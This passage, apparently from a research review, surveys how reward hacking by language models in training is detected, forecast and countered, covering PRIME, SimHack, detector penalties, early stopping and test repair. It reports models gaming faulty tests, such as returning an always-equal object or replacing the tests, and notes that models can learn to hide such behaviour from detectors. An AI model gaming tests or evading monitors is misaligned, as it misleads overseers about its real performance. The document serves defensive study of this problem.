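| Closing phrase, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | no alarm |
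| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | no alarm |

RHDA's estimate fell within the range in four runs and was five or six steps early in the other two. In repeated trials on four of the runs, RHDA's estimates typically varied by about 8 steps, compared with about 160 for the monitor. Claude Code made larger errors than RHDA even with the same underlying model, so RHDA's search procedure probably helps.

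However, RHDA worked from the logs of finished runs, in which late answers made the shortcut obvious. At step 116 of a live run, it would have no later answers for comparison. The results therefore show how accurately RHDA can date hacking after a run, which helps a team choose which saved version of a model to return to, but not how soon it would raise an alarm during one. The comparison also covered only runs with hacking, so it can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate. RHDA also sometimes misdescribed the shortcut. For example, it correctly dated the spread of the warm closing phrase but described the shortcut as padding with commentary, which could lead a team to repair the wrong part of the judge.

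The runs also suggest that a learner first finds the shortcuts most strongly associated with good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this association for each feature over the first 60 steps, and hacking began sooner on both sets of tasks when it was stronger. The covariance formula predicts this, because rewarding good answers also reinforces any feature that tends to accompany them. With only three runs on each set, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

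### Does the model know what its test will accept?

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a sign that comes before widespread hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with a test that had three loopholes. One of them accepted a program that returned an object claiming to be equal to anything. At each stage of training, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs and asked three questions about each:

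- Does the program solve the task?
- Will the test accept it?
- How could the test accept it if it doesn't solve the task?

Two judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The main measure, PRIME, is the share of known hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

The scores crossed the researchers' threshold in the order of the questions, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. PRIME reached 0.35 at step 124. At step 164, hacking reached 25 per cent of attempts, which the researchers call sustained hacking. PRIME also helped predict later hacking better than the current hacking rate alone. Among versions of the model that hacked in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, those with high PRIME scores hacked in 37 per cent of attempts 20 steps later, compared with 5 per cent for those with low scores.

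The warning came after the first hacks but before hacking became widespread. In an example that Beigi and colleagues tracked through training, the model already uses the equality trick at step 40 but treats its program as correct. By step 140, it identifies the program as wrong but able to pass the test. The threshold of 0.35 applies to these runs, and another task might need a different one. Building the set of known hacks requires examples of the loophole and a reliable test, and a developer who has both might be able to repair the faulty test directly.

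The researchers also looked for this knowledge in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a question. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for low-scoring replies from the average for high-scoring ones to get a direction in activation space. Movement along the three directions became visible slightly earlier, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. But the researchers calculated the directions from the model at step 200, when hacking was already common, so a developer could use them as an early warning only in a later, similar run.

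Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy on prompts that didn't mention a test fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. This is good evidence that the directions play a part in hacking. But ordinary failures also became more common, so removing the directions isn't a complete fix.

### Forecasting hacking before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a training run starts, when hacking will take over. For each training problem, their simulator tracks only the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else, without modelling the network.

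1. The developers train a small model several times and label every attempt. These are the reference runs.
2. The simulator learns from them how the outcomes in one batch change the probabilities for every problem.
3. The larger model attempts each problem before training, which gives its starting probabilities.
4. The simulator follows the planned order of problems, draws random outcomes for each batch and updates the probabilities. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible onsets.

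In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens what the model already does on a problem and β adds new tendencies, including those that spread from other problems. Both depend on the outcomes in the batch. The random draws matter because a rare hack has to occur before training can reinforce it. If a model hacks a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, the chance of at least one hack is 28 per cent in 16 attempts and 73 per cent in 64. In the real runs too, hacking tended to take over sooner when the model made more attempts per problem.

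Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans, defining onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average. Predicting the median of five real runs from five other runs of the same plan gave a larger error, 23.5 per cent, because onset varies a lot between such runs. On one plan, both errors were zero, presumably because hacks never made up half of the attempts in the time allowed. Without that plan, the simulator's average error was 12.9 per cent.

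The researchers also used the simulator to select four hand-designed problem orders. In real training, onset, the point at which half of the attempts are hacks, came 96.6 per cent later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The new orders only postponed hacking. The gain over a random order may be smaller, because one of the standard orders began with the easiest problems, which brought hacking on early.

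Forecasting requires a substantial fixed amount of compute. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities took 1,024 attempts on each of 992 problems, about 20 times as many attempts as a typical training run uses. The simulator is therefore worthwhile mainly for a team with many plans to compare. It also needs a reliable way to label hacks in the reference runs, so it can't predict the use of a loophole that nobody has noticed.

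### Discarding or penalising flagged attempts

A team that can identify hacks can discard them or lower their reward. Suppose GRPO samples 16 attempts, of which four are correct, four pass the test by hacking and eight fail without hacking. Passing the test gives a reward of 1, and the penalty for a hack is also 1, so a penalised hack gets a reward of 0.

| Attempts | Weight with no intervention | Weight if hacks are discarded | Weight if hacks are penalised |
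|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| 4 hacks | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 8 honest failures | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.58 |

Discarding hacks stops training from reinforcing them, while penalizing them makes them less likely. If the detector flags a correct solution by mistake, discarding it only loses a training example, but penalizing it teaches the model to avoid a correct solution. Rejection sampling fine-tuning has no negative weights, so it can only discard flagged solutions.

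Researchers compared the two responses by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests with its own. Without any intervention, the trained model hacked in about 79 per cent of attempts. With a perfect detector, the rate was about zero with a penalty and 0.9 per cent with discarding. Both models also coded better than one trained without the loophole. Discarding was slightly less effective because some attempts solved the problem but also replaced the tests. The detector didn't count these as hacks, so they stayed in the training data and continued to reinforce replacing the tests.

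To simulate the mistakes real detectors make, the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the perfect detector's labels. The hacking rate under the penalty then averaged 15 per cent, because hacking took over in one of the three runs. Early in training, almost everything such a detector flags is honest work. The untrained model hacked in 9 of every 10,000 attempts, so per 10,000 attempts the detector would flag about 8 hacks and 1,000 honest attempts.

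A detector's overall accuracy doesn't fully predict how well it will work. A probe of the model's activations was only 80 per cent accurate during training, yet penalising the attempts it flagged kept hacking at zero in all three runs. Its mistakes weren't random, and the researchers suggest that it may have picked up early signs of hacking. A language model used as a judge did worse, with 67 per cent accuracy on held-out examples but only about 50 per cent on attempts made during training. With less accurate detectors, penalising flagged attempts generally reduced hacking more than discarding them did, but it also did more damage to coding ability.

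The researchers also tried training with a prompt that encouraged hacking, then removed the prompt for the final test. This gave only modest protection, and the results varied widely between runs.

### Stopping early

Stopping early accounted for most of the recovery on BigMath, but its benefit depends on when training stops. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the share of programs that passed the full, reliable test peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and later fell to 12 per cent. Sustained hacking didn't begin until step 164, so a team that waited for it would stop more than 60 steps too late. Even PRIME's warning, at step 124, came after the peak. Between the peak and the start of sustained hacking, the model wrote more programs that passed the faulty test but only part of the full one, and these didn't count as hacks.

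A regular audit would have shown the decline in true performance, whatever its cause. The team could then return to the saved version with the best audited score. But early stopping gives up whatever the model would have learned later. The BigMath model stopped at 30.5 per cent, while training without the loophole reached 48.4 per cent.

### Repairing the test

Repairing the test removes the reward for hacking, but after a partial repair the model may switch to the loopholes that remain. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when 40 per cent of attempts were hacks, and closed two of the three loopholes for some of the copies. Within 60 steps, these copies were using the remaining loophole in 49 to 61 per cent of attempts, depending on the loophole. Their answers to questions about that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before their behaviour changed.

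Another copy continued training with the full, reliable test. Its hacking rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent. But its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73, which means it could still explain how to fool the old test. When the researchers restored the faulty test after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25 per cent of attempts in 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps the first time. So a low hacking rate after a repair doesn't show that the model has forgotten the loophole. If the same model will later train on other tasks, the team should check those tasks for similar loopholes, or restart from a version saved before hacking began.

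### Selecting less aggressively

A team that has no better test and can't identify individual hacks can still rely on the proxy less. For a model that picks the best of k answers, this means choosing a moderate k, a strategy called *hedging*. In the earlier example, which selects the shortest answer, accuracy was highest at k = 4. Hedging limits how far selection can exploit the proxy, as does a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy.

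The team can find a good value of k from a single set of labelled answers. It samples several answers to each question, has an expert label one chosen at random, and calculates the share F of the other samples that the proxy ranks below it. The labelled answer gets weight k × Fᵏ⁻¹, and the weighted average of correctness estimates accuracy for that k. The same labels work for every k, but the estimates become less precise as k grows because only the top-ranked answers keep much weight. With 400 labels, the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 175 ordinary labels for k = 4, but only about 48 for k = 16.

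### Which detectors should stay out of training?

Deng and colleagues point out that training against a detector can teach a model to hide the behaviour the detector is meant to catch. A team should therefore keep at least one detector out of training, and never use it to filter data, set rewards or choose between training settings.

Detectors that read a model's reasoning or activations are the best ones to keep out of training, because they rely on signs that can change while the cheating continues. It is safer to train on a direct check of what the model did, such as whether its program replaced the tests. If the check covers every way of replacing the tests, the model can pass it only by leaving them alone. However, this advice rules out using activation probes as penalties, and a probe was the most effective imperfect detector when researchers used it that way on Qwen3-4B.

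Using a detector to filter training data also counts as training against it. After GRIFT has selected the training data, a low GRIFT score is no longer independent evidence that the model is honest. Replacing the hints with wrong ones would be a better check, because the filter never used that test. If the detector used in training flags fewer hacks but a held-out detector flags as many as before, the team should trust the held-out detector.
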